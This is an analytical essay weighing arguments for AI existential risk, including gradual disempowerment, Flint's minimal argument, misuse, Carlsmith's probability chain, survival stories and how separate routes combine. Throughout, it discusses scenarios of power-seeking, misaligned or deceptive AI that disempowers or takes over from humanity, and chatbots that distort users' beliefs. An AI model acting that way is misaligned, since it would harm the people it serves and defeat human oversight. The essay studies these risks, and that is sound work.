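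There is a little evidence about whether people notice when AI weakens their judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with the AI's, or lead to actions that didn't fit the user's values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe risks of all three kinds seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this might be because different users were giving ratings.

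Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Some who had sent messages written by the AI later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". So people sometimes notice a problem, but their immediate approval is a poor way to detect it, and companies use such approval to train AI. The study is about individuals and their chatbots, so it offers only indirect evidence about institutions.

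Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the arguments of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit's group for leaving out resistance. Both describe many feedback loops that make matters worse and none that hold them back. But English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Government policies also differ. The European Union's labour protections may soften the shock of lost jobs, while China's government tightly controls how companies use AI. Jedlička therefore expects conflict and outcomes that vary by place, rather than a smooth global decline.

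The objection is fair, but people could resist and still lose. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The writers were in a stronger position because the studios still needed them, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that to change. Differences between countries are more encouraging, because the loss wouldn't be global if even one large country kept people in charge and could hold its own against the others. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias: societies have often corrected course, but that doesn't guarantee that they will when they face an AI with greater cognitive abilities than people.

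### Is human weakness the real problem?

Companies that cut corners, voters who believe propaganda and governments that act too late appear in both arguments. Some critics of the superintelligence story conclude that society should deal with these failings and needn't spend much effort on machines that take over. Torben Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this argument from human frailty in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Slightly condensed, it runs:

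1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty, such as ignorance, recklessness or selfishness.
2. People can therefore reduce the risk by reducing the relevant kinds of frailty.
3. There are good reasons to do this anyway.
4. So there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios about superintelligence or AI takeover.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that many serious risks would shrink if people dealt with familiar human limitations. But they reject the conclusion, because society can work on both problems and may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which human failings matter most.

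They also question the first premise, since several research groups might each act responsibly and still produce something dangerous when their results are combined. A defender can reply that failing to foresee this is also a kind of frailty. But if every bad outcome counts as frailty, the premise is true of all technology and gives no guidance about AI.

Finally, people may be unable to fix their failings well enough or soon enough. Experts as prominent as Hinton and LeCun disagree so deeply about the danger that at least one side must be badly wrong, which is a sign of human limits. With superintelligence, people might not get a second chance to correct the mistake.

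Gradual disempowerment fits the frailty argument awkwardly. The company that dropped its $5 checks wasn't foolish or wicked, and a wiser manager who kept them would have lost the business. Under Swoboda and colleagues' definition, one can call this a collective frailty. But fixing it would require changing how companies and countries compete, which better training or more careful managers would not achieve.

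### Which assumptions remain?

None of these arguments depends on AI being conscious. The frailty argument is about people, so it doesn't depend on superintelligence or AI agency either. However, it is an argument for worrying less about takeover.

The accumulative hypothesis doesn't require superintelligence, consciousness or agency, because people using AI tools could cause most of the harms it describes. Kasirzadeh's scenario assumes more. In it, botnets have become agents, and AI systems can maintain and improve themselves, so the new jobs people expected never appear in large numbers. A version without these details could still lead to a catastrophe.

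The argument from gradual disempowerment can do without dangerous goals more easily than it can do without agency. Kulveit and colleagues write that the process could occur without "any deliberate or even agentic action by AIs". The AIs don't have to seek power, but systems that manage supply chains, choose investments and run government programmes would normally need agency.

It also assumes very capable AI. Although it describes incremental progress, it requires AI to outcompete people in almost every role. In its simplified model, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, and collapse only when few tasks remain for people. AI that could do half of all jobs might therefore leave workers better off and still needed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also starts with AI capability, which leads to widespread use, then to lost jobs,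 and finally to people who can't afford to survive.

AI could be slightly worse than the best lawyers, managers and civil servants and still replace them if it were much cheaper, so it would not quite need to be superintelligent. But it would need nearly the breadth of a superintelligence, and it would need capable robots to replace soldiers and farm workers. An AI population that could do all this would come close to the one that Karnofsky thinks could defeat humanity by force. AI may instead remain unreliable at open-ended work, given the growing gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe. People would then keep many of the jobs that matter most, and companies and governments would still have a reason to listen to them.

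## How little can a case for AI danger assume?

Gradual disempowerment needs no hostile AI, but it does need AI good enough to replace people in almost every role. Alex Flint, an independent researcher, looked for an argument that asks the reader to accept less. Flint (2021), in *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, does not rely on agency or goal-directedness, and takes no view on whether AI will improve quickly or slowly, or whether the world will have one powerful system or many. The argument has four steps:

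1. **Attention.** People may soon build systems that have power over the future of life on Earth and don't need humans as working parts.
2. **Concern.** People will keep improving these systems and so gain power quickly, and past gains in human power have raised existential risk.
3. **Intervention.** Companies release AI at the pace that markets set, which suggests that nobody is choosing a safe pace.
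4. **Action.** It is very hard to prove that nothing would help, so people should look for something that does.

### Systems without human parts

Every powerful system so far has needed people to keep it running. A legal system can't process a lawsuit without judges, lawyers and clerks. Google's search engine answers a query by itself, but it would stop working without the people who maintain its data centres, routers and power supply. A few machines run alone, such as the Curiosity rover on Mars, but the rover affects the future only through the people who study its data.

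Flint thinks AI could be the first exception. The new systems might be goal-directed agents, computer emulations of human minds, or factories and government offices that people automate bit by bit. Kulveit and colleagues also start from society's dependence on people, but they worry that people will lose power when that dependence ends, while Flint worries about the power people will gain.

This premise assumes more than it seems to. By the standard Flint applies to Google, an AI has no human parts only if machines also run the power stations, repair the routers and make the chips. That is close to automating the whole economy, which many sceptics don't expect soon. But the argument doesn't need a premise this strong. Nuclear weapons gave people enormous new power, and the institutions that built them were made up of humans. An AI that sped up research could also give people enormous new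 power, even if it still depended on thousands of engineers.

### Does more power mean more danger?

People are good at improving things they can tinker with, such as aeroplanes, cookware and phones. They haven't improved human minds in this way because they can't change part of a mind, see what happens and try again. So any system made of people has parts that stay much the same. If software replaces those parts, people can improve the whole system, and Flint expects its power to grow over years or decades. Whether people hold this power for minutes before losing it to a machine or hold it for ever, human power grows fast for a time.

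Flint then notes that human power has grown over the past ten thousand years and that existential risk is now much higher, even excluding risk from AI. He compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly gets vast wealth and the ability to remake the physical world. That would probably go badly for the teenager and everyone else, though it might go well if the power came slowly, as the teenager grew wiser.

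The historical record provides less evidence than its ten thousand years suggest. Farming, writing and the steam engine made people far more powerful, but none of them gave anyone a way to end humanity. The plausible examples are nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, both from the past century, so man-made existential risk rose only at the end of that period. Some gains in power also reduce natural risks. A medieval kingdom could not have detected or deflected an approaching asteroid.

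Flint could reply that the steam engine raised existential risk indirectly, because industry later made nuclear weapons possible. But by that standard, almost every invention counts as dangerous. Including AI among the later dangers would also make the argument circular, and excluding it would still leave two examples as the evidence.

The trend also provides little evidence about gaining power *quickly*, which is the subject of Flint's conclusion, because it compares a time when people had little power with a time when they have a lot. History supports a weaker causal claim, that people can't destroy themselves without the means to do it. Whether a particular new power makes self-destruction likely depends on what the power is and who has it.

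Unlike Flint, who describes a trend, Nielsen (2025) describes a mechanism for AI danger in *ASI existential risk*. Deep knowledge of nature can be used for good or harm. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. An undiscovered technology may be a "recipe for ruin" that is cheap, easy to use and able to kill nearly everyone. One candidate is mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of the normal ones, so immune systems might not recognise them. AI that speeds up science could find such recipes sooner and help less skilled people use them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about an apocalypse in the 1990s. Its attacks killed dozens, though police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. Nielsen fears that AI would supply the competence that such groups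 have lacked.

Access matters because the risk grows with the number of groups that can make a world-ending weapon. Suppose each such group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one group uses it that year is about 0.1% with ten groups and about 63% with 10,000. Flint's comparison with a teenager leaves out this problem because it treats humanity as one person.

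The groups need not want an apocalypse. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), from the AI-futures research project AI Impacts, describes a danger it calls "human non-alignment". If people who agree about what is good in today's world had much more power, some might choose futures that others would find catastrophic.

Nielsen's mechanism is more convincing than Flint's trend, but it requires more assumptions. He assumes superintelligence, and nobody knows whether a recipe for ruin exists. But he accepts that his underlying worry is scientific ingenuity put to destructive use, so a weaker AI that doubled the speed of research would raise the same worry, though we would have more time to respond.

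### Would the argument condemn electricity?

An argument that counts against every powerful technology gives no special reason to worry about AI. AI Impacts raises this objection to the argument from human non-alignment, which applies to anything that empowers people. It raises a similar objection to the argument that AI is risky because its impact will be large. The world's electricity supply also has an enormous impact, yet nobody considers power companies an existential risk. The same reasoning might also count against everyday acts such as leaving the house, since small acts can have large effects.

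Flint has two defences. First, he claims only that fast growth in power is dangerous *by default*, and he singles out AI because he thinks it is the technology most likely to cause such growth. Second, he concludes only that people should investigate, so false alarms are acceptable if checking them takes little effort. A physicist who had applied his test to vaccines and nuclear fission in 1939 would have flagged both, then investigated and found far more to worry about in fission.

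The defence works, but it leaves most of the case to be established by the investigation. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) points out that the size of an impact is a good guide to what people can ignore, such as which flavour of jam to choose. It is much less useful for deciding whether to work on AI or on better institutions, since both are big and one person's contribution to either is tiny. A technology's danger also doesn't settle whether people should do without it. Nielsen asks whether humanity should have avoided quantum mechanics to avoid nuclear weapons, and notes that few people would simply answer yes.

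### Who sets the pace?

In 2021 Flint saw no difference between the pace at which companies were releasing AI and the pace that ordinary economic incentives would produce. He asks the reader to imagine nuclear weapons spreading at a rate set by supply and demand. That could happen to be the wisest possible rate, but it would be far more likely that nobody had managed to choose a rate at all.

In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval for one customer at a time (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The same month, the federal government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic". On 30 November Anthropic postponed its next model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay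 for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei said he might delay it further if he was not satisfied with progress by January, and the company urged the federal government to arrange pauses in AI training.

Flint's factual claim is therefore out of date, but he had allowed for this. He warned that a gap might mean only "haphazard regulation on top of haphazard AI development", which describes 2026 rather well. A government that has chosen a wise pace should at least be able to tell companies what the rules are, but in June Axios' *AI+ Government* wrote of a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual cases without clear rules. In October the administration had still not published its framework for new models, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers as one of those questions.

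So this step's conclusion still holds, but the evidence for it has to be different. In 2021 an observer could compare AI releases with what the market would produce, whereas now they have to judge whether each delay makes people safer. Anthropic's delay keeps the model from customers for six weeks, but a later release doesn't by itself slow the research inside a company. The delay may also be good business, since a model that breaks into other companies' computers could cost its developer a lot in lawsuits and lost customers.

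The inference had a weakness even in 2021, because letting the market set the pace doesn't rule out serious work on safety. Governments let carmakers sell as many cars as people will buy, but they also require brakes, seat belts and driving licences. Flint acknowledges that other safety measures are possible, and asks why a society able to choose a better pace would leave it to the market. Society could do so with cars because the rate of sale was never the main problem. The pace of AI development may be the main problem, but only if speed itself is dangerous, and Flint's historical trend doesn't establish that.

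### Is there anything people can do?

Flint argues that "nothing can be done" is a very strong claim, because it means that every possible action would fail. Physics gives good reasons to think that nobody can prevent the heat death of the universe, in which no usable energy remains, and even there he sees some room for doubt. Nobody understands AI development nearly as well. A critic might accept that some helpful action exists but doubt that anyone can find it. Flint replies that this is also an impossibility claim, because it means that every way of searching would fail.

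This reasoning leaves out actions that do harm. Some of the things people might do about AI would probably help and others would make matters worse. The argument doesn't show which are which, so someone who knows only that a good option exists could easily pick a bad one. Nielsen, for example, thinks that much well-intentioned alignment research speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

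Garfinkel (2018) argues in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* that an event can be hugely important and still give the people living through it little influence over its long-term results. An Englishman in 1780 might have realised that industry would transform the world and wanted the change to go well, but it is hard to say what he could have done that would have had a lasting and predictable effect on the world today.

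AI may be easier to influence than industrialisation was. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, whom AI Impacts quotes, guesses that the transition to AI will be faster and leave power in fewer hands while it lasts. Garfinkel supported work on AI safety and governance because there were plausible ways to help, and because he thought fewer than a hundred people were working on these problems with the very long term in mind, though that figure is now years out of date. These are still better reasons for action than Flint's, because they concern AI and the people working on it, while his rely on how hard it is to prove something impossible.

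### Rapid and dramatic change

*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* makes an even shorter case. Its first premise is that AI will probably change every aspect of life, and change it more in a short time than anything has since humans first appeared. Its second is that people find it hard to steer rapid change precisely, especially when the technology is new and when powerful countries, companies, individuals and AIs want different things. The change could therefore be very bad for people.

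This gives a reason why speed matters, which Flint's historical trend lacks. AI Impacts develops a similar idea in *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024), using the distance a car needs to stop. A driver who takes one second to react travels about 14 metres at 50 kilometres an hour before touching the brakes, and about 28 metres at 100. Better brakes can't shorten that distance. Likewise, good laws and safety methods help little if events move too fast for people to notice a problem and choose a response.

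AI could also shorten the reaction time by helping people detect and respond to threats. And it isn't clear that civilisation has survived because anyone steered it. If past societies mostly survived without steering, losing the ability to steer may do less harm than the argument implies.

Only some of the shorter argument's premises are weaker. It avoids Flint's disputed history, but it relies on a forecast of more change than in the whole human past, and someone who expects AI to matter about as much as electricity will reject that forecast at once. The argument's conclusion is weaker, since it establishes only that a terrible outcome is possible. The essay doesn't estimate how likely that outcome is and calls the debate over exact probabilities a distraction.

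The essay's recommendations are correspondingly broad. They include governments and companies that can respond sensibly to surprises, a deep understanding of the technology, peace and the rule of law. Most of these would be good ideas even if AI were harmless. The more distinctive proposals are to let AIs make mutually beneficial trade agreements with people and, very speculatively, to have many AIs wiser than present-day humans help society through the transition. But an AI that can trade has something like interests and plans, so these proposals reintroduce the assumption of agency.

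### Safe premises and specific advice

In August 2021, the researcher Rohin Shah reviewed Flint's post in the Alignment Newsletter, which covered work on AI safety. He thought one could quibble with the individual steps but that this sort of argument "basically works". He added that it shows only that AI risk is worth looking into, and that justifying the work researchers do, especially in alignment, takes much more specific and detailed arguments.

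That limit comes from how Flint built the argument. Suppose a homeowner finds a damp patch on her ceiling. She can be almost certain that water is coming from somewhere, and that is reason enough to put down a bucket and look in the loft. The claim that a roof tile has cracked is riskier, because a cracked tile is only one possible source. But it gives her a reason to call a roofer, who won't help if the water is coming from a leaking pipe.

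Flint expects researchers to stop treating agency as a necessary premise, as they earlier stopped relying on a sudden leap in AI ability. Garfinkel, though, advises suspicion when a community changes its reasons for being interested in AI but stays just as interested. Dropping agency makes the case for concern harder to refute, but it also leaves the cause of the danger unspecified. If the danger is AI with the wrong goals, alignment research addresses the cause. If the danger is what people will do with AI, obedient systems could make it worse, and restricting access matters more. If the danger is speed, the remedy is to slow down. Flint's argument is compatible with all three possibilities. It can justify paying people to investigate and preparing for an emergency, but choosing among the remedies requires the kind of disputed premise he left out.

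## Do several separate routes make a stronger case than one argument?

Flint tried to make the case for AI danger harder to reject by giving it less disputable premises. Another way is to offer several arguments. A reader who doubts that superintelligence is coming may still worry about misuse, and one who doubts that AI will have dangerous goals may still worry about gradual disempowerment. Whether the extra arguments make a catastrophe more probable depends on how the arguments are related.

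Engineers use a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces an accident back to its possible causes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the "gates" that join its branches. At an AND gate every cause has to occur, so each further requirement makes the accident less likely. At an OR gate any one cause is enough, so each further cause makes it more likely. A *minimal cut set* is a combination of failures that is just enough to cause the accident. A case for AI danger can do without superintelligence if at least one minimal cut set doesn't include it. Few people have tried to quantify such a tree for AI catastrophes. According to the same paper, work on the subject usually expresses uncertainty through stories and scenarios, which makes that work hard to use for decisions.

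### A chain of six premises

Carlsmith's argument requires all six of its premises to come true by 2070. In 2021 he gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Probability of all so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build highly capable AI that plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
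| 3. It is much harder to build such AI without unintended power-seeking than to build AI that has this flaw but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The problem grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and warned readers not to rely on it. His low guesses for the premises gave about 1%, his high guesses gave about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

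The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021. Companies already sell agents that plan, and Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best AI researchers in 2027. Setting both premises to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives a product of 9.9%, roughly double Carlsmith's original figure. Any further increase has to come from the premises about whether people can make such systems safe and contain the ones that go wrong.

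The figure also covers only one kind of danger. Carlsmith leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, and those in which misaligned AI does damage without seeking power. He calls the estimate a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, because one of his premises could be false and a catastrophe could still happen. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive to do so. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases.

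### Does a long chain bias the answer?

Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks Carlsmith's 5% estimate is far too low and partly blames the method. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that people who want to seem reasonable give middling probabilities to every uncertain step. Three steps at 50% each give a combined probability of 12.5%, but six give 1.6%. Carlsmith's estimate falls between the two, so it may reflect the number of steps more than anything about AI. This error is known as the *multi-stage fallacy*.

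Soares tried the method himself. He put the three premises of a shorter version of Carlsmith's argument at 85%, 95% and 95%, which gives 77%. When he split the argument into six, his quick guesses gave 69%, so the extra steps cost him eight points. But Carlsmith's own figures for the three-premise version were 65%, 35% and 20%, which again give about 5%. Most of the gap between the two men therefore comes from what they believe about AI. They differ most over whether misaligned systems, once in use, would disempower people on a catastrophic scale, which Soares puts at 95% and Carlsmith at 20%. (Carlsmith admits that he had grown used to his six premises by the time he wrote the shorter version, so its close agreement with the longer one is weak evidence that his method is sound.)

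The more serious problem is that steps can share a cause. Suppose a catastrophe requires two failures: a company releases a dangerous system, and a government doesn't stop it. Suppose also that the world is equally likely to be careless, in which case each failure has a 90% chance, or careful, in which case each has a 10% chance. Each failure then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying them gives 25%. But the failures tend to happen together, so the true chance of both is half of 81% plus half of 1%, which is 41%. With six such failures, the true chance is about 27%, while multiplying gives 1.6%.

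Conditional probabilities avoid this mistake. If the company has failed, the future is probably a careless one, so the chance that the government fails rises from 50% to 82%. Carlsmith's figures are conditional, but he accepts that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true and to adjust their later estimates enough.

Carlsmith doesn't accept that long chains are always misleading. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities, because the prediction requires several unlikely things. Squeezing it into one sentence would only hide them. He also doubts that all the steps in his argument share a cause. For example, how hard it is to align AI has no obvious connection with how well governments respond to accidents. The objection to long chains is a good reason to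 check them against a shorter chain and a direct guess at the conclusion, but it doesn't establish how much to raise the estimate.

### Counting the ways to survive

Soares suggests writing a chain for survival as well. For example, survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research community. Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would put survival at only 22.5%. Carlsmith replies that the chain requires too much, because people might survive without one of the three. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* similarly objects that Carlsmith asks how people might avoid a catastrophe, when he should ask how they could reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely, which requires more to go right.

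Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from survival too, but they treat it as an OR gate. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

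AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each a 10% chance of working arrives at a 66% chance of destruction, and an optimist who gives each a 90% chance arrives at 0.01%. Their estimates of the chance that each one fails differ by a factor of nine, which multiplied over four failures becomes a factor of 6,561 in the chance of destruction.

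Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, for example at least 5%. This adds little support to Carlsmith's similar estimate, because any four steps at 50% each give 6.25%. The estimates also cover different periods, since Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years and Carlsmith stops at 2070. The four-step method is more useful as a check on optimists. Someone who is 80% confident that AI will never become extremely powerful must also be more than 75% confident that people would survive if it did, or their estimate of the risk will not be below 5%.

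Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objects that the four layers of protection are related. For example, a world that can't agree to ban dangerous research may also be bad at supervising it. Grossi argues that this makes the risk higher than it first seems for someone with no idea which layers will hold, and adds that any such estimate is uncertain because we don't know which possibilities it leaves out.

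The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that people who list ways to survive will overestimate the danger if they miss one, while people who list ways to be destroyed will underestimate it. Dung's example of a way to survive that could be missed is a world with many powerful, misaligned AIs, in which each stops the others from taking over. Adding a catch-all category for "everything else" doesn't help, because nobody can judge the probability of scenarios that nobody has thought of. Dung therefore proposes using the first method for an upper bound and the second for a lower bound. If the lower bound is above the upper one, at least one estimate is wrong. Both bounds depend on accurate estimates, so a destruction story gives no true lower bound if its author has exaggerated one of the premises.

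### Adding up separate routes

Arguments that drop different assumptions may describe different routes to catastrophe. Suppose there are three, with chances of 5%, 3% and 2%. These figures are invented, as are all the others in this part and the next. If the routes are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or 90.3%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.7%. If a sceptic then shows that the first route is impossible, the chance is still 4.9%, whereas someone who had relied on the first argument alone would have no argument left.

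The gain is smaller if the routes overlap. If the second and third catastrophes could happen only in futures where the first also happened, the total would be 5%, and the extra routes would add nothing. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a failure by either the company or the government were enough for a catastrophe. The chance of at least one failure would be 75% if the failures were independent, but it is 59% because they tend to happen in the same careless futures. A shared cause makes it more likely that every step of one argument holds, but less likely that at least one of several routes leads to disaster. To be consistent, anyone who allows for shared carelessness when multiplying the steps of one argument also has to allow for it when adding up several arguments.

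Routes can also share their first steps. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives this formula for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives and p₂ the chance that it then takes over. The other two probabilities are the chances of two further failures, either of which makes the takeover fatal. The factor (1 − p₃) prevents double counting by including the second failure only where the first hasn't happened. The formula has two routes to doom, but both depend on p₂, so a sceptic who halves p₂ also halves the probability of each route.

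The routes in the debate about AI share steps in the same way. Both of Sotala's scenarios need AI with the wrong goals, so solving alignment would block both. Gradual disempowerment and an attack by a huge population of AIs both need systems that can do nearly everything people do. Misuse of a narrow but powerful tool has the least in common with the other routes, so objections to them are least likely to apply to it, and it adds the most to the overall case. Sienicki and Sienicki accordingly reject any single formula for all routes. They argue that how much blocking one route reduces overall risk depends on the alternatives and the weaknesses they share.

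It is also easy to add up different outcomes by mistake. Suppose the 5% route ends in extinction, but only a tenth of the catastrophes on the other two routes would be permanent. The chance of some catastrophe is still 9.7%, but the chance of an existential one is about 5.5%, and it falls to 0.5% without the first route. Several routes may then make a strong case that AI could cause a catastrophe, while the case for extinction depends almost entirely on one of them.

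### How much of the risk needs superintelligence?

Suppose superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving this century. If it arrives, the chance of a catastrophe is 20%, and if it doesn't, the chance is 4%. The total is

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 10% + 2% = 12%.

The case for danger doesn't logically depend on superintelligence, because catastrophe is possible without it. Yet 10 of the 12 points come from futures where superintelligence arrives. These two claims are compatible, but people who argue about whether AI is dangerous "even without superintelligence" often hear one as denying the other.

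If superintelligence turned out to be impossible, the risk would be 4% rather than 2%, because the futures without it would be the only ones left. Superintelligence also causes fewer than the 10 points that come from the futures with it. If terrorists with weaker AI would have caused a catastrophe in 4% of those futures anyway, superintelligence adds 16 percentage points of risk to half of all futures, or 8 points overall. Someone who gives up the premise should therefore lower their estimate from 12% to 4%, which leaves them a reason to worry that is a third as strong as before.

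The result also depends on how likely superintelligence is. The table keeps the 20% and the 4% and changes only that.

| Chance of superintelligence | Risk with it | Risk without it | Total risk | Share of risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 points | 3.6 points | 5.6% | 36% |
| 50% | 10 points | 2 points | 12% | 83% |
| 90% | 18 points | 0.4 points | 18.4% | 98% |

With these figures, superintelligence accounts for most of the risk once its probability exceeds one in six. Forecasters who expect it within a few years have little reason to leave it out of their own estimates, even if they leave it out of an argument meant for sceptics. For someone who thinks superintelligence very unlikely, the main question is whether the evidence for misuse, accidents and gradual disempowerment supports a figure as high as 4%.

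Carlsmith makes a similar judgement about his own premises. He thought a power-seeking catastrophe could happen even if one of them were false, but he added only a percentage point or two to his 5% estimate to account for this. He also wrote that he would be much less worried, at least about the next half-century, if he learned that one or more were false. This suggests that most of the danger he has in mind depends on planning and strategic awareness. It doesn't show how much of the risk depends on superintelligence, because his premises require less than that.

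### Why have the arguments changed?

A sceptic may find all these routes suspicious. If people worried first about a sudden superintelligence, then about gradual misalignment, and now about misuse and lost influence, perhaps they decided that AI was dangerous and have been looking for reasons since. Flint's argument, which also drops agency, could look like one more of those reasons.

Tom Adamczewski, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, traced part of this history in 2019. He found that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* combined a focus on alignment, the assumption that AI would improve in a sudden jump, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe was likely. The argument depended on the jump, which explained how one system could get far ahead of all the others, why developers couldn't learn by trial and error, and why an AI might behave well until it was too strong to stop.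 According to Adamczewski, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace then dropped the jump but kept the alignment problem. They argued that human values could slowly lose their influence as misaligned AIs spread through the economy. Others turned to misuse, war between great powers, and competition that erodes what people value. Adamczewski found these newer arguments less detailed, and noted that the dangers unrelated to alignment were rarely existential in scale.

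After a conference on AI safety, Ngo wrote *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), which listed at least six distinct reasons people gave for working in the field. They ranged from the old worry about machines that maximise a badly chosen goal to the bare claim that AI will have a large impact. One is that no human is safe with absolute power, so even an AI that faithfully carried out a kind person's wishes might lead somewhere terrible given enough time. Ngo called the spread of arguments weak evidence against their quality, because a field whose conclusions stay the same while its reasons change may be engaged in motivated reasoning.

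"Weak" is the right word, as another set of invented figures shows. Suppose a real danger would attract many different arguments 80% of the time, and a false alarm that people wanted to believe in would attract them 90% of the time. Someone who started out 50% confident in the danger should drop to 47%. Ngo, crediting Beth Barnes, offers a comparison with nuclear weapons. Before anyone had built them, people could have feared that a government would use them deliberately, that they would go off by accident, that a chain reaction would grow much larger than expected, or that they would destabilise politics. A movement against them in the 1930s might have been just as divided about its reasons, and it would have been right to worry. The comparison shows that a real danger can attract many arguments, but not that AI is such a danger, since a false alarm can attract many too.

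In the interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel criticised the quality of the arguments. He said that the older ones used vague concepts and toy examples, and that almost no sceptical experts had gone through them point by point. He objected, for instance, to inferring that AI will be dangerous from the claim that most possible AI designs would be. Most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's windows leave at least one open, but engineers don't choose arrangements at random, so nobody expects planes to fly that way. He found some newer arguments more plausible, but they rested largely on a few recent blog posts. He still supported the work, but he wouldn't have wanted to commit millions of dollars and many careers to the field on that basis alone.

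People accused of moving the goalposts have several replies, one of which is that they have refined a single argument. Carlsmith says that the basic idea has stayed much the same for him and many others, and that he never thought it needed a sudden jump. His report also answers part of Garfinkel's complaint, since it is long and considers objections.

Another reply is that different people are now making the arguments. A reader who commented on Adamczewski's summary suggested that some people were surely already worried about misuse in 2010, and that the community concerned with AI has since grown to include them. A group's average opinion can change as people join, even if no member changes their mind. The same reader pointed out that some early worries had nothing to do with sudden growth, such as whether an AI that rewrites itself would keep its values. Omohundro's argument that a chess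 machine would have a reason to resist being switched off didn't depend on a sudden jump either. Another commenter thought that many people who had cited a sudden jump considered it unlikely but worth preparing for. If so, lowering its probability would have weakened their case without refuting it.

These replies explain how the arguments could have changed for good reasons, but they don't show that each person's did. Adamczewski noted that it was often unclear which argument motivated whom. Carlsmith acknowledged that most of the people he discussed AI risk with had been drawn to the subject because they were worried about it. That could distort anyone's judgement, which matters because readers who use Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth premise are relying on his judgement and can't check it as they could a mathematical proof.

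### Refinement or rationalisation?

One way to tell the difference is to check whether the conclusion changes when the premises do. In the example above, someone who stops believing in superintelligence should lower their estimate from 12% to 4%. If they stay at 12%, they must now think the risk without superintelligence is three times as high as they thought before, and they should be able to say what they learned about misuse or accidents that raised it. If they learned nothing, they are rationalising, because losing one argument is not evidence for another.

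By this test, Christiano and Grace do fairly well. On Adamczewski's account, they gave up the sudden jump and seemed to take no position on whether the slower harm would be existential, so their conclusion weakened along with the premise. Someone who replaced a sudden takeover with misuse and still called extinction likely would do badly, unless they had new evidence that misuse could kill everyone. The test can't be applied to most people, because they never wrote down a separate figure for each route. Carlsmith covered only one route, but he gave a figure for each of its premises, so when he revises his total, a reader can at least ask which premise has changed.

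Sceptics can fail the test too. The optimist in Cappelen and colleagues' example was 90% sure that scientific barriers would stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, and estimated the risk at 0.01%. If progress in AI reduces that confidence to 10%, the optimist should raise the estimate ninefold, to 0.09%. Sceptics also change arguments while keeping their conclusion if they say first that machines will never plan, then that they will plan but never deceive anyone, and then that people will easily catch them.

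A refined argument should also make predictions that could count against it. If AI improves gradually, people should see small failures before large ones, as Garfinkel said in 2020, and weak systems should get caught trying to deceive people. If years of more capable AI had produced neither, an advocate of the gradual version would have had to lower their estimate of the risk. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the sort of failure that this version predicts, and a believer in one sudden jump had less reason to expect it. It is less clear how much the attack should raise anyone's estimate of an existential catastrophe, because a visible failure also gives people a chance to prevent the next one.

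## How much do present systems already show?

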